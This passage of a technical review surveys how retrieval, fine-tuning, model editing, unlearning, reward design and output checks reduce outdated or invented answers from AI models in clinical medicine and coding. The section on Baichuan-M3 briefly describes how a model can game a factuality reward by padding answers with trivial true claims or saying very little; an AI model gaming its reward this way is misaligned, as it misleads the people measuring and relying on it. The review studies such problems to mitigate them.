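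Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the index contains the right passage 95% of the time, the system runs a suitable search 95% of the time, and the ranking selects the passage 95% of the time. The passage then reaches the prompt in about 86% of cases. If the model uses it correctly 92% of the time, every step succeeds in about 79% of cases, although the model may answer some of the others correctly from memory. Losses like these may help explain why search tools made so little difference to accuracy on current guidance in TempoMed-Bench.

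### When the right guideline is in the prompt

ChronoEvo, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tests only the last step. They collected earlier and later versions of the same guidelines and had GPT-5 extract the changed recommendations, then check each one against both texts. This left 1,709 changes in 12 categories, such as a new dose, a narrower group of patients or one recommendation replacing another.

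The benchmark has three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the clinical topic. In the prior-only condition, it also receives the old recommendation and its year. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the old recommendation, supporting text from the new guideline, both years, and an instruction to update the recommendation. The comparison of 14 models uses the full-evidence condition, so it shows the errors models make after retrieval has succeeded.

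GPT-5 graded each answer on three criteria. Recognition means the answer reflects the substance or direction of the change. Clinical correctness means it is consistent with the new recommendation. Full incorporation means it includes every clinically important part of the change, such as eligibility and dose. The recognition–incorporation gap is the difference between the recognition and full incorporation rates.

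| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |

Some gap between recognition and full incorporation is unsurprising, because the prompt makes recognition easy by telling the model to update the old recommendation, and full incorporation is a strict standard. The middle column probably matters more to a doctor.

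Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied in most detail, gave incomplete answers 41.5% of the time, but only 5.9% of its answers kept clinically meaningful outdated content. More often, it dropped a condition, misstated the strength of a recommendation or applied one to the wrong group. Outdated content was more common when the new guideline adjusted an existing recommendation. The rate was 10.7% for changes in strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% for additions.

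The test's design may explain some of the missing details. The prompt asked for a concise answer, and Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning mode off and a limit of 256 tokens. Qwen3-4B did worse on longer recommendations. GPT-5 selected the supporting text and wrote the reference answer, so if the reference included a detail that the supporting text lacked, every model would lose credit for omitting it.

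Qwen3-4B fully incorporated replaced recommendations least often. It recognized 94.5% of the 73 replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of removals. Dropping a recommendation is simpler than replacing it with one that has its own conditions. However, the variation across all 12 categories could be due to chance, and replacements and removals were the only pair that still differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

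Two surgeons, one orthopedic and one cardiac, checked 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 92.3% recognized the change, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated the change. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect and the other 83 left something out but were consistent with the new guidance. The sample deliberately overrepresented some categories, including replacements, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. But they show that the gap isn't just a result of automated grading. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient than the surgeons, rating 57.3% of the same answers as fully incorporating the change.

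Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old recommendation. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6% and outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. This makes sense if the main problem is dropped details, because the instruction was about which source to trust. An instruction to include every condition and threshold might help more, but they did not test one.

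Larger models were better overall, but the gap hardly narrowed with size within a model family. Moving from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B changed the gap by 1.5 points, which could be chance. The only commercial models tested were three versions of GPT-5.6, so the results don't show how well GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude models would do.

### When the right documentation is in the prompt

For software, *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries. The changes appeared in versions released after December 2023, and the models' training data ended before then. The libraries' maintainers had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another in 45 cases, modified a function in 128, and added one in 97. The model had to write a short example that used the current version correctly.

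Every prompt included a description of the change. Some also included the documentation, with the function's parameters and usage notes. In another condition, the researchers asked the model to reason first and then review its own code for outdated functions and invented arguments. They ran each example that at least partly adopted the change, using the library version in question.

| What the prompt contained | Answers that adopted the change | Share of those that ran | Share of all answers that adopted the change and ran (calculated) |
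|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and self-review | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

(The last column pools all 2,970 answers, whereas the other two average the rates for each model and type of change.)

Documentation made the largest difference, and it also helped the newer models in LibEvoBench. But even with the full documentation in the prompt, a third of the code that adopted a change failed to run.

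The reported 11.33% gain from reasoning and self-review is relative, and amounts to about 7.5 percentage points. Most of it came from self-review. One low starting score also inflates the average. CodeLlama 13B's success rate on modified functions rose from 14% to 64%, which accounts for about a fifth of the overall gain.

Even with documentation and self-review, 195 answers did not adopt the change at all. In 42% of these, the model ignored the change. Ashik and colleagues describe how GPT-4o mini, asked to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`, called the older `unique` instead and used the new name for a variable. Modified functions were the hardest of the three types, and the most common error with them was to use the right function but ignore the change to its parameters. As with the dropped conditions in ChronoEvo, the models often picked up the main change but missed the details.

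Another 781 answers adopted the change but crashed. Wrong parameters caused 27% of these failures. Retrieval can't fix the 48% that were unrelated to the change, such as ordinary syntax errors. Code that ran may still have computed the wrong result, because the test only checked that it ran.

These models are old, and several are small. GPT-4o mini, the best of them, produced working code for 215 of the 270 changes in the final condition, so current models would probably do considerably better.

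The way a system organizes documents can matter too. In *KCoEvo*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) converted library histories into a graph whose links record whether each function stayed, moved, changed its name or disappeared. Given old code and a target version, the system follows the links from the old function to its equivalent in that version. The model writes out this path and then the new code. In one set of migrations from minor to major versions, the share of DeepSeek-V3's answers with the right function call rose from 15.7% to 95.4%. The share that passed a stricter check that also covers syntax and arguments rose from 9.3% to 75.0%.

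Much of this gain probably arises because the path includes the name of the replacement function. That is a legitimate use of retrieval, but it requires a complete record of what changed. A program can extract that record from a software project's source code. For clinical guidelines, Zeng and colleagues had to use a language model to read both versions and infer the changes.

### Two product comparisons with opposite winners

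Commercial tools combine all the steps. Two studies from June 2026 disagree about whether specialized medical tools are better than general models. OpenEvidence gives clinicians answers with references, and the company estimates that 40% of physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI comes from the publisher of a medical reference that more than three million healthcare providers use.

In *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They first used 500 questions from two public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, and had a panel of three AI models assess the answers (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that on MedQA, which consists of medical licensing questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence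 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. It also reports that on HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

Peer reviewers objected that general models are trained on the answers to these public questions, so Oermann and colleagues added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 assessed each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it. The general models again performed best.

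Both toolmakers rejected the study. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, citing the contaminated benchmarks and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said it had refused the researchers' request for access to its system to build a competing tool. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate criticized the small, non-reproducible sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The researchers had published their scoring rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set of 100.

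Possible contamination is a good reason to discount the two benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to discount the 100 new questions. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, two outside experts Spichak interviewed, found the new questions the most convincing part. Ghassemi also thought fluent, conversational answers would give general models an advantage with the physicians. The MedQA ranking is already out of date. In *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, Bruce (2026) reports that the company's Darwin model scored 100% in September, though the worry about public questions applies to that score too.

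The second study found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The physicians judged questions that matched their specialties and didn't know which systems had written the answers. They rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the rest.

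OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and planned the analysis in advance. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the questions and 0.09 on ease of checking. They also compared answers rather than counting errors, so an answer rated more accurate could still contain a dangerous mistake.

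In each study, the winner was the kind of system that the questions came from. Feng and colleagues say that the NYU questions came from a hospital's own version of ChatGPT, and doctors may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues' physicians also preferred OpenEvidence on 187 questions from HealthBench, the benchmark on which it had scored about 25 points below GPT-5.2 at NYU. The two studies also used different graders, scoring methods and product versions, and any of these differences could have reversed the result.

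Neither study measured what retrieval contributes. Feng and colleagues turned on web search for all the general models, so they compared several systems that could look things up. OpenEvidence's answers may also draw on its training data, since its chief executive has confirmed that its model was trained on the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A fair test would run one model on the same questions with and without a document collection and count the errors. Neither study measured patients' health either, and Ghassemi sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves it.

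### Bad sources and misplaced trust

A model can follow its source exactly and still give a wrong answer if the source is wrong. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026) reports that *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a paper in October because its authors had not reported the dosing of metformin, one of the drugs in the trial. The journal published a new version the same day. If an index still holds the first version, a model could retrieve an account of the trial without the dose and might fill in the dose from memory.

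Other retracted papers have no such replacement. The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction* reports that a journal withdrew a paper on a trial of Amgen's drug Tavneos after findings by the US Food and Drug Administration. An operator therefore has to remove some papers, replace others and keep checking papers that were sound when they entered the index. Retraction Watch's public database can help, but it can't flag a flawed paper until the journal has issued a notice.

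Sources can also conflict when neither is fraudulent. For example, American and European limits for blood lead differ, and a search may return both. Extra documents can make a model contradict itself more often, as they did in Wu and colleagues' test. Retrieval from a hospital's own records can fetch a false statement that someone entered in a patient's notes, and models often accept such statements. Web search widens the collection to pages that anyone can publish.

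Citations help only readers who open them. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 gave unsound references with both correct and incorrect answers, so a reference is weak evidence that the answer is right. Someone has to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the claim for this kind of patient at this dose, not just check that the reference exists. A busy doctor may skip that step because the answer already looks well sourced.

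In the main analysis of Feng and colleagues' study, the physicians saw the answers without their citations, yet OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality. Some answers name guidelines in the text, which gave the physicians some basis for judging, but they couldn't follow the references from the answers. They typically spent about two minutes on each comparison. The rating therefore reflects how authoritative the sourcing seemed and isn't evidence that the citations supported the claims.

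Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general models, partly because it gives references. But he thinks it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient.

### Which failures retrieval fixes

Retrieval works best when the model lacks a particular fact and a current document states it plainly. Llama 3.1 could not have learned the 2024 European blood-lead limit from its training data, but it could have copied the figure from a document in its prompt. For such facts, retrieval removes the cause of the error if the search runs and finds the right page.

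Giving the model current documents can also sharply reduce invented names and versions if the system looks up the exact item, as Sonatype's tool did for GPT-5 Nano. General background helps less. When Spracklen and colleagues gave DeepSeek Coder statements about real packages, it still invented packages at about three-quarters of its original rate. A model given a list of suitable packages can still name one that isn't on it, but looking up that name in a registry shows whether the package exists.

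Giving the model current documents makes outdated advice less common but doesn't eliminate it, and some answers become incomplete instead. An answer that recommends the new drug but omits the restriction on who should take it can look more trustworthy than an obviously outdated one, because it cites the right guideline.

Retrieval doesn't fix most reasoning errors. For example, the models that attributed a cough to enalapril, even though the cough began before the first dose, already had the dates they needed. Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from guessing when the search finds nothing, and it can make answers less consistent because searches on different days may return different pages.

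Giving the model current documents makes some errors easier to find. A doctor who doubts a dose can compare the answer with the cited passage instead of searching the literature, and a program can do part of that comparison. The comparison only shows whether the answer matches the passage, so the doctor still has to judge whether the passage is current and applies to the patient.

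## Can errors be trained or edited out of the model?

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can still repeat an outdated dose or an invented package name when a search fails. Developers can change the weights instead. In small models, this has removed most instances of a targeted error, at least on prompts similar to those used in training. It is harder to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. One editing method appeared to do almost no harm in its first test, but it cut small models' general coding scores by about 90% in a larger test.

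### Four ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, such as questions based on a revised guideline, and makes the answers in them more likely. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring can penalize unsupported claims, or rank "I don't know" above a poor guess, as Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds would.

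Model editing alters selected weights to try to change one association, such as which function the model writes after certain lines of code. Unlearning makes an unwanted output less likely and does not require specifying a replacement.

All of these can use the same machinery. A common choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

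output = W h + (α/r) B A h

Here h is the layer's input, r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the strength of the change. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 65,536 when r is 8. Training this smaller set takes fewer computing resources, but the added term still acts on every input that passes through the layer.

### Further training on cancer guidelines

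Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, used guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network to update Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They showed the model current recommendations and, whenever it rejected one, recorded the answer it gave instead. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn these disagreements into practice questions about 2,530 patient cases, in four formats. The best format was extended matching, in which several similar patients share one list of possible answers, so the model has to distinguish between recommendations that are easy to confuse.

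The main test was a different task, working out the stage of a cancer in 1,992 cases based on American registry data. HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' conversations with chatbots, tested whether the update had damaged the model's other medical skills.

| Qwen3-4B | Staging accuracy | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Further training, short answers | 62.7% | 0.253 |
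| Further training, extended matching | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Retrieval grounding | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Further training therefore improved performance on a related task without measurable damage, and Llama 3.1 8B gained about as much. This is stronger evidence than Wu and colleagues' result, because they tested preference tuning on the same recommendations they had used for training. RECIPE nearly matched the staging gain but cut the model's broader score by more than half.

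It is less clear that the gain came from updated knowledge. Updating the model raised its liver cancer score on MedGUIDE, an older test, from 63.1% to 82.1%, although the liver cancer guideline had not changed. The training must have taught the model some general oncology or exam technique along with the revisions.

On MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions, the model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Huang and colleagues blame the answer key, which is largely outdated, so current advice counts as wrong. That is plausible, since the model's accuracy at staging current lung cancer cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. But GPT-5.4, with no update, scored 82.1% on the old key and slightly beat the small model on staging overall, so a model can evidently do well on current cases without doing badly on the old key.

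### Rewarding claims that check out

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on an open medical model with 235 billion weights. During training, one program splits each answer into factual claims. A second searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

The obvious reward would subtract the share of bad claims from the score for the answer's medical quality. A model can exploit that by padding its answers with true but trivial statements, or by saying very little. The team therefore merges near-duplicate claims, gives more weight to claims that are central to the answer, and phases the penalty in:

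reward = task score − λ × weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims

The factor λ rises with the task score, from about 0.01 at a score of 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.99 at 0.95. When a tenth of the claims are unsupported, a weak answer loses almost nothing, while an excellent one loses about 0.10. The model first learns to answer well and then to leave out claims it can't support.

| Model | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | HealthBench score |
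|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 4.68% | 3.64% | 66.2 |
| Baichuan-M3 with it | 2.45% | 2.07% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 2.37% | 2.78% | 63.3 |

Refuted claims fell by nearly half, while the HealthBench score fell by only 1.1 points. However, the 2.45% rate is a share of claims, and the program that splits up answers found about 47 claims in an average text. At that density, an answer would still contain about one refuted claim on average. The evaluation also used a more careful version of the checker that had supplied the reward, so errors that both versions miss would not show up. During training, the system reused stored verdicts for similar claims, and the team acknowledges that it could treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same.

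A side experiment bears on whether rewards cause hallucination. The team started each run from the same earlier version of the model and changed only the reward. With no factuality term, the HealthBench score was highest, at about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. A plain penalty stopped the rise but badly damaged the model's medical reasoning. The phased penalty lowered the hallucination rate to about 3.5%, with a score of about 0.665. This is close to the experiment that Naboulsi's citation study lacked, and it supports the incentive account. However, it covers only one model, and it uses long medical answers rather than short factual guesses.

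The reward seems to have changed the model's output more than its internal knowledge. When the team compared the two after training, 44.9% of the refuted claims matched the model's internal knowledge, a higher share than before. The team concludes that the remaining hallucinations are predominantly honest errors, but 44.9% is less than half. The finding is discouraging for stale knowledge either way, because a model that has only learned an outdated dose can still give that dose when its output matches its internal knowledge.

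### Editing functions and package names

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tried ten editing methods on three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. They wanted the models to replace deprecated Python functions with their successors, such as PyTorch's `torch.svd` with `torch.linalg.svd`. They kept only prompts on which the model wrote the old function in all three attempts.

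The most effective method, AdaLoRA, also changed the model's output on about half of unrelated code. Lin and colleagues' variant, AdaLoRA-L, first measures how strongly each layer affects the prediction of each new function. It then edits only the layers that matter mainly for the target function, not those that matter for all functions. Lin and colleagues compared AdaLoRA-L with a method by Chong Wang and colleagues that doesn't change the weights. Wang's method scans the model's output for a deprecated name, replaces it with the new one and has the model continue from there.

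| Range across the three models | AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA-L | Replacement in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New function on the edited prompts | 98–99% | 98–99% | 98% |
| New function on reworded prompts | 79–94% | 82–93% | 66–84% |
| New function in different code | 58–74% | 74–84% | 97–98% |
| Same function as before on unrelated code | 49–55% | 80–88% | 86–99% |

AdaLoRA-L's edits carried over to different code in roughly three cases out of four, and HumanEval scores barely changed. Simple replacement did better on different code and also works on closed models. But it takes about twice as long and corrects only the name, leaving the model to fill in the parameters from what may be outdated knowledge. AdaLoRA-L was much better at reproducing the whole correct line on the prompts used for editing. In different code, it did so only 10–21% of the time, although other arguments may also have been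 valid.

Invented packages are harder to correct because they have no single correct replacement. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' study that made a model invent packages in more than half of its attempts. Its method, BOUND, finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones. It then trains small LoRA additions to those matrices to favor the real names, suppress the invented ones and otherwise keep the model's predictions unchanged.

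Edits that each used only 50 prompts cut the average share of recommended packages that did not exist from 44.6% to 9.0% on those prompts, and from 44.2% to 15.3% on new ones. First-attempt scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, changed by less than 1.5 points. But when the models wrote code instead of listing packages, the share of nonexistent packages fell only from 26.2% to 22.8%. Programmers mostly use these models to write code, so the larger drops overstate the practical benefit.

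Some rival methods seemed to do better because the model had almost stopped naming packages. After full fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 recommended no packages at all in installation commands, real or invented. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues count answers with at least one real package, which became slightly more common under BOUND. An edited model might still recommend real packages that are wrong for the job, or fall back on well-known ones, and their measures wouldn't detect either problem.

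### Suppressing the old function

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* compares eight unlearning methods on three small code models and includes AdaLoRA-L as a competing method. Gradient difference, which had the best balance, trains the model away from completions that contain the deprecated function and reinforces other completions the model had already produced for the same code. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B on code not used in this training.

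| Method | Deprecated function | Recommended replacement | HumanEval, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 20.0% | 51.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 51.2% |
| Negative preference optimization | 12.9% | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Training on random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.7% | 86.2% | 4.3% |

The last row undermines the favorable result that Lin and colleagues reported earlier. AdaLoRA-L still installed the new functions, but the models lost most of their ability to program, with HumanEval scores falling by an average of 89.6% across the three models. Lin also worked on the unlearning study, so the test did not come from a rival group. Lin and the other researchers on that study attribute the damage to editing at scale, where many replacements are applied one after another. The two studies' setups also differ in other ways, since DeepSeek-Coder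 scored 29.9% before editing in one and 57.3% in the other.

Gradient difference worked less well on functions deprecated after the model's training cutoff. StarCoder2 still wrote those functions 16.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier, and DeepSeek-Coder showed a similar gap. The later group contained only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder. If the pattern holds, unlearning is weakest on the most recent changes, where developers need it most.

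Suppressing a deprecated function also does not ensure that the model will use its successor. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* that one unlearning method cut StarCoder2's use of deprecated functions from 57.4% to 11.7% on the code used for unlearning. But the share of outputs with neither the old function nor its successor rose from 35.4% to 69.7%. When they also trained the model to prefer the successor, use of deprecated functions fell to 4.2% and the successor appeared in 51.6% of outputs. The combined method still lowered first-attempt HumanEval scores by 1.4 to 2.8 points in the four models tested.

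Tran and colleagues count a third function as a mismatch. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* treats some third functions as legitimate, because there are several ways for a program to check whether an object has reached its target. Both studies identify functions by name without running the completed programs, so they can't show how many of these third functions would have worked.

### When the old answer is the right one

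A developer whose project depends on an early version of PyTorch needs `torch.svd`, because `torch.linalg.svd` does not exist there. A model edited to always write the new name will give this developer code that crashes. The measures above all count any use of the old function as a failure, so none of them would record this as damage.

In medicine, Huang and colleagues describe a change in the care of certain inoperable thyroid cancers. Whole-body imaging with radioactive iodine was once routine, but newer guidance recommends going straight to radiotherapy or drug treatment. A model that had lost the earlier standard might describe a scan from those years as a mistake, or fail to explain why treatment waited for it. Their updated model's lower score on the outdated lung cancer answer key is good for patients treated today, but the same loss of older knowledge could be a problem for a doctor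 reading an old chart.

Training examples that state the library version or the guideline's year might preserve both answers.

### How often the work must be repeated

Training or editing a small model takes little computing time. AdaLoRA-L takes about four seconds per edit, BOUND under two minutes for a batch of 50 prompts, and gradient difference about eight hours for a whole set of functions. Preparing the material takes longer. The function studies all rely on the same list of 145 old and new names, which someone has to extend whenever a library changes. For the cancer questions, clinicians reviewed a 10% sample after each round of writing. In the final audit 94.8% passed, so about one in 20 of the unreviewed questions may have been faulty.

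A change to the weights also starts to go out of date as soon as it is made. BOUND treats a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, so the training can make a model less likely to use a good package published later. Baichuan-M3's fact checker can consult the newest guideline during training, but the finished model can't. A hospital or software company would have to update its model repeatedly, but the main results here come from a single round of changes. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated edits damaged general abilities or made models forget.

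### What is known about the largest models

Most of these results come from small open models. The code models have between 1.3 and 8 billion weights, and the cancer study updated models with 4 and 8 billion. Baichuan-M3 is the only large one. Outsiders can't edit a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable because they have no access to its weights. These experiments also don't show whether the side effects would be smaller in closed models.

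Frontier models appear in these studies only as unmodified comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 staged 65–67% of the cancer cases correctly. Further training brought a 4-billion-weight model almost level with them on that task, but they scored about twice as high as the smaller model on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.2's rate of refuted claims was about the same as Baichuan-M3's after its factuality training, and OpenAI's newer models guess much less on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Training can evidently reduce false claims in large models too, but these comparisons don't show which methods the companies used or what they gave up.

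## Can errors be caught before they do harm?

Neither retrieval nor retraining removes every error, so developers also check a model's output before anyone acts on it. Each check compares the output with something else, such as a second answer, a patient's record, a package registry or the result of running the code. A check misses any error that also appears in the source it uses for comparison. For example, if a patient's record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that repeats the mistake will pass a check against that record.

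### Asking the same model again

A model that is guessing often guesses differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this into a measurement. They sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

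H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If a model is asked ten times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and answers KRAS G12C (correct) six times and KRAS G12D (incorrect) four times, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things.

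Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and older open models. Given one wrong answer and one right one, semantic entropy rated the wrong one as more uncertain 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that also counts differences in wording. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a launch date as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", it treated them as different and so rated a correct answer as uncertain.

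Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong. If Llama 3.1 gives the old blood-lead threshold ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for a consistently correct answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy scored these errors higher than correct answers only 36–54% of the time, compared with 82–92% for errors that varied.

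That failure is almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected errors that the model repeated each time it was asked. The more informative finding is that, in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as size increased, while repeated errors did not. If this holds for today's models, asking again catches a smaller share of errors as models grow.

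Adding other signals of consistency can still miss errors that a model repeats. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that blocked answers with a low average score on three measures: agreement among three answers, stability when the question is reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini tended to pick one and stick to it, and the gate let through seven of ten such answers. Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all ten, but it also made each model decline one of ten questions it could have answered.

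A model can also reread its own answer and look for mistakes. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. The model answers, then names the most serious error, if it finds one. The system retrieves a similar case from a collection of earlier mistakes and their corrections, and the model writes a new answer. Finally, the model compares the two answers and keeps the original if the revision looks worse.

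| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% | 85.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 94.1% | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3% | 98.0% | No |

Showing the models past mistakes without the critique did little, so the critique probably produced most of the gain. The model also has the discharge summary, where it can find details it overlooked, so the critique isn't purely a self-check. When instructed to find an error, BioMistral, a medical model, often produced unrelated medical text instead.

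The size of the gains is uncertain. GPT-4o marked the answers, and Liao and colleagues corrected its marks using a sample of 100 answers that medical students had also judged. The correction enlarges every difference by a quarter, and it depends on only 13 answers that the students considered wrong. The paper also gives two figures for how many of the 100 answers GPT-4o rejected, 37 in the text and 15 in the table of GPT-4o's errors.

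### Asking a different model

A second model helps catch errors if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6%. They therefore fed one model's answers to another and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on science questions, a classifier that used Qwen's own activity ranked errors above correct answers 82.5% of the time. One that used only Llama 3.1 70B's activity reached 87.4%, and combining the two reached 87.9%. Because the second model needs only the text of the answer, an open model could in principle check a closed one this way.

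Different models still share some mistakes. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, so any of them could well have approved those names when checking another's output.

 

Models from the same family may share more blind spots. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a coding system that passes a request to Llama 3.3 70B when Llama 3.1 8B keeps recommending suspicious packages. The larger model also failed on 71 of 85 such requests. This is limited evidence of shared blind spots, because these were the hardest requests, and the package detector would repeat any false alarm whichever model wrote the code.

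A second model can also grade the output directly. *Artificial Authority* describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3-mini scored summaries of patient records. Its scores agreed closely with clinicians' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement), and it took 22 seconds per summary instead of about ten minutes. But the scores cover nine qualities, including organization, so a model can agree with clinicians about a summary's general quality and still miss a wrong dose.

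### Checking each claim against the record

Comparing claims with a patient's record checks them against a source outside the model. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits a hospital summary into short statements and the patient's record into facts. For each statement, the system retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, and Llama 3.1 70B labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. One summary stated that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. The system flagged this because the nursing notes gave a planned procedure as the reason.

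To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labeled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labeling each statement. On summaries written by a model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences.

Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact is therefore better at this than the average clinician rests on an uneven comparison. VeriFact's figure measures agreement with a consensus, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement between two people and falls when either makes a mistake. If there were only two labels and mistakes were independent, two clinicians who agreed on 88.5% of single claims would each be right on about 94% of them. The same calculation gives about 92% for whole sentences. By this estimate, VeriFact is level with a clinician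 on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

VeriFact's performance also depends on retrieval. When it retrieved five facts per statement instead of 50, agreement on single claims fell from 88.8% to 70.9%. Its verdict can also depend on the order of the facts. One claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. VeriFact rejected it when the facts were listed by relevance but accepted it when they were listed chronologically.

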